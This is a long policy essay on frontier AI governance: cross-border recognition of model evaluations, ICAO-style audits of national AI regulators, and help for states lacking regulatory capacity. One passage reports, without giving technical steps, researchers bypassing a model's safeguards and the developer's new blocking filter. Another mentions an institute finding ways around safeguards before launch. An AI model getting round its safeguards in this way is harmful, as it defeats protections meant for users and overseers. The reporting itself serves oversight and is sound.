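As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally agreed to accept another's evaluations of frontier models. The closest step is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments, including those of France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, signed in Paris on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other companies also signed, but the United States and China did not. The declaration promises common technical standards, a public repository, and a standard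 format for publishing non-sensitive evaluation findings. These measures would make it easier for one state to use another's results, but no signatory has to do so.

Australia plans to require all frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The new regulator will soon need to decide whether a test by a British or American institute is enough to meet the evaluation requirement.

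### A model licensed in A and offered in B

Suppose a developer has a licence in state A for a new model and wants to sell access to it in state B, which has a small regulator. Both states belong to a treaty with minimum criteria for tests, security and incident reports. B's regulator could divide the evidence like this:

| Subject | What B would need to see | What B could accept unseen |
|---|---|---|
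| Licence | Its conditions, expiry date and any waivers | A's routine correspondence with the developer |
| Evaluator | Who chose it, who paid it and its links to the developer | Personnel records |
| Dangerous-capability tests | The exact model version, tools, number of attempts, scoring method and margin of error | The questions, if the evaluator explains how it wrote and checked them |
| Safeguards | The kinds of attack the testers tried, and how many succeeded | Step-by-step instructions for the attacks |
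| Security of model weights | The level required and the date of the last inspection | The detailed defences, as long as the weights stay in A |
| Incidents | Every serious incident involving the model | Minor faults |

Much of the evidence on testing follows Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which explains what others need to trust or repeat a test. It advises evaluators to withhold some material from the public but allows them to share more with trusted governments. The treaty should count B as a trusted government, so that B could ask for the questions or the attack methods if it had doubts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to log the changes they make to a test between runs. This log would help B because it could show that A's testers had stopped trying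 to improve the model's score too early.

Any set of tasks is only a sample, so the Canadian guidance recommends that evaluators report a margin of error with almost every score. That margin can change B's decision. Suppose B refuses any model that can complete more than 20% of a certain type of hacking task. If A's testers report that a model completed 8 out of 100 tasks, the likely range is about 4% to 15%, and B can reasonably accept the result. If they report 15, the range is about 9% to 23%, so the model may be over the limit and B should ask for another test with new tasks.

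B should also retest, or ask another institute to do so, in these cases:

- The developer changes the weights, connects the model to new tools or lets customers use far more computing power per task.
- People in B will use the model in a language that A did not test.
- A serious incident occurs, or another evaluator finds a dangerous ability that A missed.
- The test questions may have leaked into the model's training data.
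- B has chosen the model for a random check, which gives A's regulator a reason to be careful with every model.

Some of these changes are hard to notice from abroad, so the licence should identify the exact version of the model. It could do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. A's inspectors could check the hash against the model on the developer's servers and tell B when the model changes.

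### Saved work against shared mistakes

Repeating every test in every country would waste the time of the few specialists who can run them. If thirty countries each tested a model, their regulators would compete for these specialists, and the developer would have to give thirty teams access to a version without safeguards, which would increase the risk of a leak. Small countries might do superficial tests just to show that they had done something.

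If every state accepted A's licence, no other regulator would be looking for A's mistakes. Suppose each regulator has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and any regulator that finds it warns the others. The table gives the chance that all of them miss it. In the middle column, their errors are unrelated. In the last column, half of each regulator's 10% comes from a blind spot they all share, such as a test they all use that the model can recognise.

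| Regulators that test the model | Unrelated errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that when regulators share a blind spot, a second test helps much more than a third. More tests of the same kind hardly help in that case, so the second regulator should use different methods. Using different methods would also answer part of Romano's objection that common rules lead regulators to make the same mistakes.

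A reasonable rule would require the lead state's regulator and one other to test each frontier model, and the remaining parties to accept their results unless one of the reasons for a retest applied. Neither the developer nor the lead state should choose the second regulator. Both tests could run at the same time, to avoid a delay like the one that followed the FAA's approval of the modified MAX. For an American or Chinese model, the second regulator would probably have to come from a third country, since neither government is likely to let the other test its best models with the safeguards removed.

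## Auditing national regulators against the common standards

A state that accepts foreign licences relies on the regulator that issued them, so it needs to know whether that regulator does its job. A conformity audit is an outside check of whether a national regulator's laws, staff and practice meet the common standards. Auditors of an AI regulator would check whether it can test models and inspect developers, and whether it does so. They would not test models or inspect developers themselves.

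The best-documented programme of this kind is in aviation. ICAO says it audits the government authority responsible for airlines and other aviation companies, and does not audit the companies directly. Since 1999 it has audited 187 of its 193 members, including the United States and China in 2024.

### How ICAO audits a regulator

ICAO chooses which states to audit by looking at their earlier results, the amount of air traffic and their progress on known problems. An audit has four steps:

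1. **Questions.** The auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions". The 2020 edition, which they used from 2022 to 2024, had 790. One of them asks whether the state makes sure that radio navigation aids get regular test flights. The auditors have to check the reports of those flights as well as the rules.
2. **Findings.** If the auditors cannot get enough evidence that the state complies, they mark the question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. The burden of proof is therefore on the state.
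3. **Corrective plan.** The state must explain who will fix the problem, how and by when. The plan has to be realistic and cover the whole finding before ICAO accepts it.
4. **Follow-up.** ICAO closes a finding only after it has checked evidence that the state has fixed everything in it. It can check new laws and procedures from its headquarters, but it usually has to visit to see whether inspectors follow them.

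The state's score is the share of questions it satisfies:

score (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

The score leaves out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft manufacturing in a country with no manufacturers. All the others count equally, so the score depends heavily on which questions are included. For this reason, an expert group wanted a set of questions that was "focused, balanced, and comprehensive", according to ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*.

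### Good laws and weak enforcement

Every question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of a regulator's work. The table gives ICAO's average scores for 159 states, in per cent:

| Element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed national rules in line with ICAO's | 65.8 | 74.9 |
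| 3. Organisation | A regulator with clear duties, enough people and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Up-to-date manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks that applicants meet the requirements before they start | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of licence-holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
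| 8. Resolving safety issues | Action, including penalties, to get problems fixed on time | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The overall average rose from 62.47% to 68.67%. ICAO (2025) gives 67.71% for the same date in a paper for its Assembly, so the decimals may not be reliable.

States have improved more at setting up an oversight system than at using it. The first five elements, which cover laws, staff and procedures, gained an average of 9.6 points, while the other three gained 3.7. About 45% of states still have no complete programme for checking that airlines continue to comply, and around 40% have no working procedure for penalising an airline that fails to fix a known fault. ICAO considers the shortage of staff the main obstacle.

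*Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a presentation by Singh, an official in ICAO's Asia-Pacific office, describes countries whose practice fell well short of their rules. One country's guidance called for test flights of its instrument landing systems every six months and of other navigation aids once a year, but nobody had calibrated the equipment at two airports since 2019. In another, the government's own safety unit warned repeatedly that test flights were overdue, but the state kept all the equipment in service. An auditor who read only the regulations would have been satisfied with both countries. Similarly, a state could copy every criterion of an AI treaty into its law without ever sending an inspector to a data centre.

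A state that does well in one audit can also do worse in the next. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states over ten years, it found 50 cases of improvement, by an average of 21 points, and 39 of decline, by an average of 15. ICAO regards this as a sign that audits work, but its Assembly paper has less encouraging figures for 2022 to 2024. In that period, 25 cases improved by an average of 11 points and 17 declined by an average of 17, so the total gains and losses almost cancel out. Changes to the audit questions may explain some of the declines.

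The average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO, and the weakest areas were still surveillance, qualified staff and resolving safety issues. ICAO's *Insight* (2026) reports that auditors identified 2,862 findings that year and closed 985.

Many of the scores behind these averages are old. ICAO carried out 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024, and at that rate auditing all 187 states would take more than 15 years. The official who now runs the programme thinks ICAO should consider time limits on old results, but it has not decided on any.

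### Why audits cannot take all the credit for fewer accidents

ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection. The projection multiplies the growing volume of traffic by the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999. Since ICAO began its audits in 1999, the actual number has fallen well below the projected one.

This shows that flying has become safer, but the projection assumes that the accident rate would never have improved without the audits and other efforts of the period. Aircraft technology also improved in those years, and ICAO lists this among the causes. ICAO has audited nearly every state, so there is also no good comparison group.

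*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that over a longer period, the number of accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. The audits did not exist for the first 55 of those years, so this comparison also can't show whether they reduced accidents.

Year-to-year changes in accident figures can also be misleading. In 2025 accidents on scheduled commercial flights fell from 95 to 85 and fatal accidents from 10 to 4, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. This problem would be worse for AI. If the worst accidents are very rare, several years without one would be weak evidence that regulators were doing well, so auditors would have to judge regulators mainly by their work.

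### What follows a bad result

Most findings lead only to a corrective plan. ICAO has a faster procedure for a "significant safety concern", which arises when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. As Singh explains, a committee reviews the evidence within 15 days, and the state then has 15 days to respond. If the response is inadequate, ICAO informs all its members. If the state has not resolved the concern after 90 days, ICAO publishes it on its public website.

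At the end of 2024, nine concerns remained unresolved in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records only one new concern from 15 audits and other checks in 2025.

ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its airlines, but its warnings carry weight because other governments can restrict flights. Thailand, which depends heavily on tourism, had a significant safety concern from 2015, an ICAO warning about its regulator's staffing and procedures. In December 2016 Thailand's prime minister met the head of ICAO, and they agreed to speed up work on resolving it, according to Wings' *ICAO assists Thailand with safety oversight audit finding* (2016).

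A regulator can be poor even if an audit finds no significant safety concern. The Air Current reported that ICAO's audit of the FAA had found none at a time when lawmakers were criticising the FAA's oversight of Boeing. The "significant safety concern" category is for immediate risks, and a regulator can be too close to a manufacturer for years before anything goes wrong.

A government can also put off an audit. States postponed ten activities in ICAO's safety programme from 2022 to 2024 and another seven in 2025. ICAO can respond with a mandatory request for information and then, if necessary, a significant safety concern. An AI treaty would need a similar power and much shorter deadlines, since a developer could train an entire new model during a delay of a few months.

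### How shipping, banking and the United States do it

IMO audits of member states have been compulsory since 2016 and run on a cycle of about seven years. Auditors nominated by other member states check whether a country carries out its duties under the main shipping treaties, both for its own ships and in its ports. The country must then produce a corrective plan. IMO circulates the lessons from groups of audits without naming the countries, which probably makes governments more candid but gives outsiders little information about any particular country. As Trager and colleagues note, IMO, like ICAO, has no enforcement powers of its own. The pressure to comply comes from inspections in foreign ports.

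The Basel Committee's assessors, mostly experts from other member countries, compare a jurisdiction's published banking rules with the Basel standards. They grade each part of the rules and the rules as a whole, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and the committee publishes the full report. Because the overall grade is not an average, serious gaps in only two of the 14 parts of its rules gave the EU a poor result in 2014, even though the other 12 each received one of the top two grades. The weakness of this method is that it doesn't cover how supervisors apply the rules. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank review supervision separately.

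The FAA has rated foreign aviation regulators on its own authority since 1992. It checks them against ICAO's standards and puts each country in Category 1 (pass) or Category 2 (fail). Airlines from a Category 2 country generally cannot start new services to the United States, and US airlines cannot put their own flight numbers on those airlines' flights. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023.

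| Programme | Who audits | What becomes public | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | ICAO staff and experts lent by states | Scores, and urgent concerns after 90 days | A corrective plan, and restrictions by other states |
| IMO | Experts nominated by other states | Little, unless the state agrees | A corrective plan, and closer checks in foreign ports |
| Basel Committee | Mostly experts from other members | The full report and its grades | Damage to the country's reputation |
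| United States | FAA staff | The category | No new flights to the United States |

The American rating has the most direct consequences, because the same government judges the regulator and controls access to a huge market. But the arrangement is one-sided, because few countries could realistically keep American airlines out, even when they doubted the FAA. Two auditors can also disagree for years. ICAO withdrew its concern about Thailand in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the country to Category 1 until 2025. If the United States or China rated other countries' AI regulators on its own, the ratings could easily become a bargaining tool, as the EU's decisions on Swiss stock exchanges did.

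### A proposal to certify countries

Trager and colleagues propose applying the method of ICAO and IMO to AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. In the version they sketch, the country would have to license large models, the companies that train them and large data centres.

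The organisation would also look at results, following the example of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. The task force assesses countries on 11 outcomes as well as on their laws. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how far this has reduced money laundering.

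Trade restrictions would give countries an incentive to become certified. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains had used AI from an uncertified country, and would refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. Certification could require a country to have both rules in national law. Punishment for a country that lost its certificate would then be automatic, and governments would need to make a political effort only to avoid it.

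The proposal covers civilian AI only, and Trager and colleagues deal with several objections to it:

- **Inspectors could leak secrets.** National regulators would inspect their own companies, so international staff would rarely see how a model works. Setting good standards may still require some secret knowledge. The organisation could limit this to a few trusted staff, as the IAEA does with intelligence about nuclear sites, but some states would still refuse to share it.
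- **The great powers disagree about AI.** They have a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and no equally clear one here. The proposed remedy is to reserve seats on the governing board for the most advanced AI states, or to begin with a smaller group of countries.
- **Some states cannot run a regulator.** The organisation could monitor companies on their behalf.
- **A large market might leave.** This could set off a series of departures. The agreement might then shrink to a weaker version in which each country decides for itself whether to restrict trade, or collapse.

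Keeping auditors away from companies helps protect secrets, but it also weakens the audit. An auditor who sees only the regulator's files cannot tell whether the regulator's tests missed something. The treaty could let auditors accompany the regulator on a few inspections, or let them run the same trials on every regulator, using secretly trained models, so that states could compare the results.

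The threat to cut off trade could deter a small state from attracting developers with lax licences, since it would lose access to chips and customers. The threat would do much less to deter the United States, because other countries depend on American models and chips and would hurt themselves by refusing them. The import ban is also too broad, because so many companies use AI that customs officers could not trace it through the supply chains of ordinary goods. A ban on selling access to models from uncertified countries would be easier to enforce.

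### Scoring an invented AI regulator

ICAO's eight elements need little change to fit AI. Suppose auditors have a list of 60 questions for a state that hosts one frontier developer. Five do not apply, for example because the developer never releases its model weights to the public. The state satisfies 38 of the other 55:

| Element | Example of a question | Satisfied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Can inspectors enter data centres and see training records without the developer's consent? | 7 of 8 | 88% |
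| Regulations | Do national rules cover every minimum criterion in the treaty? | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Organisation | Is the regulator's budget independent of the companies it licenses? | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Qualified staff | Can the staff judge whether a dangerous-capability test was thorough? | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Guidance and tools | Do they have written methods and secure computers for testing? | 4 of 5 | 80% |
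| Licensing | Do the files show that they considered the test results before granting each licence? | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Surveillance | Have they inspected the security of every licence-holder in the past year? | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Resolving safety issues | Did developers fix known faults by the deadline? | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| **Total** | | **38 of 55** | **69%** |

The state satisfies 38 of the 55 questions, for an overall score of 69%, the same as ICAO's world average for 2025. It scores much higher on the first five elements (28 of 34 questions, or 82%) than on the last three (10 of 21, or 48%).

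Suppose the state's one failure under legislation is on the question in the table, so inspectors can enter a data centre only if the developer invites them. After a suspected theft of model weights, the developer could keep inspectors out while it deleted the records. This failure takes only 1.8 points off the total, the same as an out-of-date manual. Scoring each element separately does not reveal the problem either, because at 88% legislation looks like one of the state's strengths. If the state corrected its 16 other failures and left this one, it would score 98%.

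The state could also raise its score by arguing that some questions don't apply to it. If it persuaded the auditors to drop five of the questions it had failed, it would score 38 out of 50, or 76%, without changing anything. The auditors should therefore decide for themselves which questions apply and publish their reasons.

ICAO partly deals with the problem of averages by calculating separate scores for its priority questions and for the last three elements, but these scores are also averages. An AI treaty should add a list of questions that every state must pass, whatever its overall score. These could cover whether the regulator can inspect without consent, whether it can stop a training run, and whether it is independent of developers. The list would have to be short, or almost every state would fail and other governments would learn very little from the result.

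AI audits could be much more frequent than ICAO's, because so few countries host frontier developers. Auditing each national regulator every year, and again after any serious incident, would be manageable. The auditors should come from countries that do not compete with the audited country in frontier AI. They could publish the scores and most failures, but withhold security weaknesses, as with notified differences. ICAO publishes its safety scores but releases its aviation security results only to member states on a secure website, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*.

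A state that fails a compulsory question should face consequences quickly. In the example, the state might have 90 days to give its inspectors a right of entry, after which other parties could refuse to recognise its new licences. Changing the law might take longer, but in the meantime the regulator could make consent to unannounced inspections a condition of every licence and withdraw the licence of any developer that turned its inspectors away.

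## Helping states that cannot yet run a licensing regime

Some states would fail an audit only because they lack the people and equipment. A treaty could provide these states with expertise, give them more time, or bar frontier training in their territory until they can supervise it. How much help a state needs depends on its role, since most countries will never have a frontier developer to license.

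### What a frontier AI regulator needs

| Need | What it is for | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Entering data centres, demanding records, refusing a licence and stopping a training run | The regulator can only ask for cooperation. |
| Evaluators | Testing models and judging other people's tests | It has to take the developer's word. |
| Secure computers | Running dangerous tests and storing the results | The regulator itself may cause a leak or an accident. |
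| Access to models | Testing new models before release, without their safeguards | The evaluators have nothing useful to test. |
| Inspectors | Checking security and looking for undeclared training runs | Licence conditions exist only on paper. |
| Competitive pay | Keeping experienced staff | People leave for the companies they used to regulate. |

In aviation, ICAO standards require states to give their regulators enough qualified staff and money, but ICAO only recommends that they pay well enough to recruit and keep inspectors. AI companies can offer evaluators far higher salaries than most governments can, so an AI treaty should let regulators pay above normal civil service rates and fund the extra pay from licence fees.

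### How many governments come close

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. The budget may shrink slightly, because DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026 to 2030.

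The institute lacks legal power over developers, the first item in the table. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member complained that Anthropic had released two new models even though the institute had found ways around their safeguards before launch. The member wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models.

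The American equivalent, CAISI, appears to be smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Its work has grown since then, but the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage still thinks the British institute has more overall capacity, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than either, because it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it created the office in 2024, but that number includes people who promote AI research and help businesses use AI.

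The international network of government AI institutes has ten members, including the EU, and China and India have bodies outside it. So roughly a dozen of the world's more than 190 governments can do some testing of frontier models, and most of that dozen have far fewer resources than Britain.

### The same gap in aviation and medicines

In some regions, the gap between aviation laws and their enforcement is much wider than ICAO's world average. At the end of 2024, West and Central Africa scored 82.6% on legislation, above the world average, but only 35.7% on resolving safety issues, compared with 57.1% worldwide. A government can copy a model law in a few months but may need years to train inspectors who can tell an airline to stop flying.

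States are also often weak at investigating accidents, the lowest-scoring of ICAO's eight audit areas, with a world average of 56%. AI regulators will probably find this hard too, because working out why a model misbehaved takes rare skills and the developer's full cooperation.

The World Health Organization (WHO) grades medicines regulators on a scale that would suit AI better than a percentage:

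| Maturity level | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Has some elements of a regulatory system |
| 2 | Performs some of the essential functions |
| 3 | Runs a stable, well-functioning system |
| 4 | Performs at an advanced level and keeps improving |

In the early 2020s WHO rated medicines regulators in about half of its member states at level 1, roughly a fifth at level 2, and fewer than a third at levels 3 and 4. Progress is slow. Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3 in 2018, and by August 2025 only nine of the continent's 54 countries had done so. AI regulators lack the decades of shared methods and training courses that medicines regulators can draw on.

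WHO approves a vaccine for purchase by UN agencies only if the regulator in the producing country has reached maturity level 3 for vaccines. A country with a weaker regulator can still make vaccines for its own people, but its manufacturers lose access to a large international market. Both the manufacturers and the government therefore have a reason to improve the regulator.

### How access disappeared in June 2026

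Even a well-staffed regulator can do little if it cannot access the model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

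The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special danger, because weaker models found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable was available worldwide again the next day. The Commerce Department's letter confirmed that neither model needed an export licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

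At the end of August, the Dutch government answered parliament's questions about the case in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026). The state secretary's written reply clarifies that Americans had lost access too. The government had received no warning, and it agreed that Europeans had had no say in the decision and no way to appeal. Europe had no model of a similar level, though freely available models were getting close. Aerdts judged the effect on Dutch companies limited because the restrictions had ended and there were enough good alternatives, but did not assume that the next such decision would do as little harm.

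Unlike a company, which can switch to another model, a regulator that has to decide on Fable 5 must test that model. The order would also have stopped foreign evaluators, including British ones, from working inside Anthropic's offices. This is a problem for the suggestion, recorded by Byrne, that independent experts could work inside AI companies.

Developers themselves can also withhold models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TNW. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. The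 institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier, so this may not become a lasting policy. But a new regulator in a small country cannot count on access when even the British institute, the best-resourced in the world, can't.

A paper from the University of Surrey on the June case advises mid-sized countries to negotiate access guarantees with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. A treaty could include such a guarantee for every party. The clause might read: "No Party shall prevent an evaluator designated under this Treaty from testing a model that requires a licence." The United States would probably insist on a security exception. Drafters could accept one that let a state object to a particular person, as long as the state had to admit a replacement within days.

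### Matching the duties to the state's role

The capacity problem shrinks if the treaty asks less of states that have less to supervise. The lead-state rules suggested earlier for cross-border training create three roles, which need very different regulators. The staffing levels are rough guesses:

| Role | What the state must be able to do | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Has users only | Understand licence reports, restrict sales and act on incident warnings | A few officials |
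| Hosts data centres | Also inspect security, check what large customers are running and shut down a run | A team of engineers and inspectors |
| Leads on licensing | Also test models and decide on licences | Dozens of evaluators, plus inspectors and lawyers |

Britain's £66 million a year for 100 technical staff comes to about £660,000 per person, which also covers other staff, research and grants. At that rate, a regulator with 30 technical staff would cost roughly £20 million a year. If thirty countries each set one up, they would spend about £600 million a year and need 900 specialists, who would be harder to find than the money. Sharing one institute of Britain's size would cost each country £2.2 million a year.

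### Sharing or borrowing a regulator

The EU's AI Office already acts as a regional regulator, supervising developers of general-purpose models on behalf of 27 countries. It can do this because the member states gave the EU power to make binding law, which most regional organisations lack. In other regions, each country would have to pass a law giving the shared regulator's inspectors the right to enter data centres and stop training runs.

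Aviation has several regional safety bodies that help small states inspect airlines or investigate accidents. Other countries need to know whether these bodies are competent, so ICAO created a programme to assess them. The programme began as an idea in 2017. ICAO first intended to recognise the bodies that met its criteria, but later replaced recognition with a score that shows how confident states can be when they delegate work to a body.

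The programme has moved slowly. ICAO piloted assessments of three bodies, in Central America, West Africa and the Pacific, before the pandemic. It completed the first assessment under the revised programme in October 2024, when it reviewed the East African Community's safety agency on general criteria and aircraft airworthiness only. Another African body was due to follow by the end of 2026. Assessment is voluntary and regional bodies must pay for it, though ICAO plans simpler fees to encourage more of them to take part. An AI treaty should make assessment compulsory and pay for it from a common fund, because the bodies that most need checking may be the least able to afford it.

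A state could also rely on another country's regulator. Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention lets the country where an aircraft is registered transfer some of its safety duties to the country where the airline using it is based. Responsibility for those duties moves too, and other parties to the article must respect the transfer once they have been notified. This is useful when an airline leases an aircraft registered in a distant country.

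A country with one promising AI company might similarly ask Britain or Japan to license it. This would be much quicker than building a regulator, and local officials could learn by working alongside the foreign staff. But the borrowed regulator would be loyal first to its own government and might have little interest in a foreign company's application. The agreement should therefore set deadlines for decisions and specify which state answers to the other parties for a mistake. A country should also avoid borrowing a regulator from a government whose companies compete with the applicant.

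### Private assessors and an international testing service

Private assessors cost a government the least, because the developer can pay them. But like classification societies in shipping, they may be lenient with the companies that pay them. Even if the state chooses the assessor, it needs some qualified staff of its own to notice when a report leaves out an obvious test, and to make the final decision on whether a dangerous model gets a licence, which should not be left to a private company.

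An international testing service would give small states expert assessments without requiring them to hire experts. WHO's prequalification programme does something similar for medicines and vaccines. Its specialists assess a product and, with the manufacturer's consent, share the full report with national regulators, who aim to decide within 90 days and can still refuse the product.

The AI version could employ evaluators from many countries and test each frontier model for any party that asked. It could also serve as the second regulator that tests each model. But it would have to hold, or at least use, versions of the most dangerous models without safeguards, which would attract spies. Running the tests on the developer's own computers would reduce this risk, as long as the evaluators could check which model they were testing.

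Access to models is likely to be the main obstacle. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by TNW, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, Washington could see an international body that tests American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The access guarantee would therefore need to be in the treaty before the service hired anyone.

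### More time, and its risks

Treaties often give poorer countries longer to comply. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures, lets each developing country sort its duties into three groups. The country must carry out the first group when the agreement takes effect (the least developed countries get an extra year), the second after a transition period, and the third once it has had time and received help. Countries also set the dates for the second and third groups, so they can leave the duties they find hardest until last.

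This flexibility works fairly well for customs, where a slow country mostly harms its own trade. But extra time can become permanent. The WTO's rules on intellectual property originally gave the least developed countries until 2006 to comply with most of them. Governments have extended that deadline three times, most recently to 2034. They had good reasons, but a 28-year delay would make an AI treaty meaningless in any country that hosted frontier training.

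An AI treaty should let a state delay only the duties it does not yet need to perform. A country with no frontier data centres could have several years to train inspectors, but it should appoint a contact for incident warnings immediately, because that costs almost nothing. If a developer wanted to start a large training run there sooner, the country should have to train its inspectors earlier.

### No training without a qualified regulator

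The treaty could also bar a state from hosting licensable training until it has a qualified regulator. This would be stricter than WHO's similar rule on vaccines, because it would stop the activity itself and not just exports. The stricter rule is reasonable because a vaccine that a country makes for its own people poses little danger to other countries, whereas thieves could use a stolen AI model anywhere.

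The rule would work best if a state could meet it with a shared or borrowed regulator. The state could then attract a data centre without waiting years for its own institute, as long as somebody competent supervised the work. The state would still need the power to send in inspectors and cut off the electricity. A conformity audit would establish whether the arrangement was good enough.

| Remedy | Likely cost | Main risk |
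|---|---|---|
| Regional regulator | Shared between members | It lacks legal powers in some of them |
| Private assessors | Mostly paid by developers | They go easy on their customers |
| Borrowed regulator | Fees to the other state | The other state puts its own interests first |
| International testing service | Shared between all parties | It cannot get access to models |
| Phased deadlines | Little at first | Governments keep extending them |
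| No hosting without a regulator | Lost investment | Established AI powers use it to keep others out |

### Whether strict criteria shut poorer states out

Poorer countries could fairly object that rich countries wrote the criteria to suit institutes they already had. A state that failed the audit would lose investment, and without AI companies it would find it harder to train the people it needed to pass. Criteria justified on safety grounds might then preserve the lead of the United States and China.

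A bare licensing duty would avoid this objection and give every state the same right to issue licences. But foreign customers and governments would probably distrust an AI licence from an unknown regulator, much as seafarers' certificates lost credibility in the 1980s. A licence that meets common criteria would help a small country's developer reassure them.

This reply is convincing only if states have a realistic way to qualify. The treaty could require auditors to visit within six months of a state's request and to publish their reasons if the state fails. It could also let the state appeal to a panel that includes countries without frontier developers. The treaty should also pay for training. Assistance for poorer members seems to be one of the features that attract states to environmental treaties, and the sums here would be modest.

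For now, the rule against hosting would affect few countries. Dutch members of parliament put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5% and the American share at about 80%, figures that Aerdts traced to a 2025 Epoch AI study. Most poorer countries have far less than Europe. A poorer country that does attract a frontier data centre should be able to afford inspectors, since the site will cost billions of dollars and the developer can pay a licence fee. The fee should go into a fund that the developer cannot cut off, so that the regulator does not depend on its only licence-holder's goodwill.
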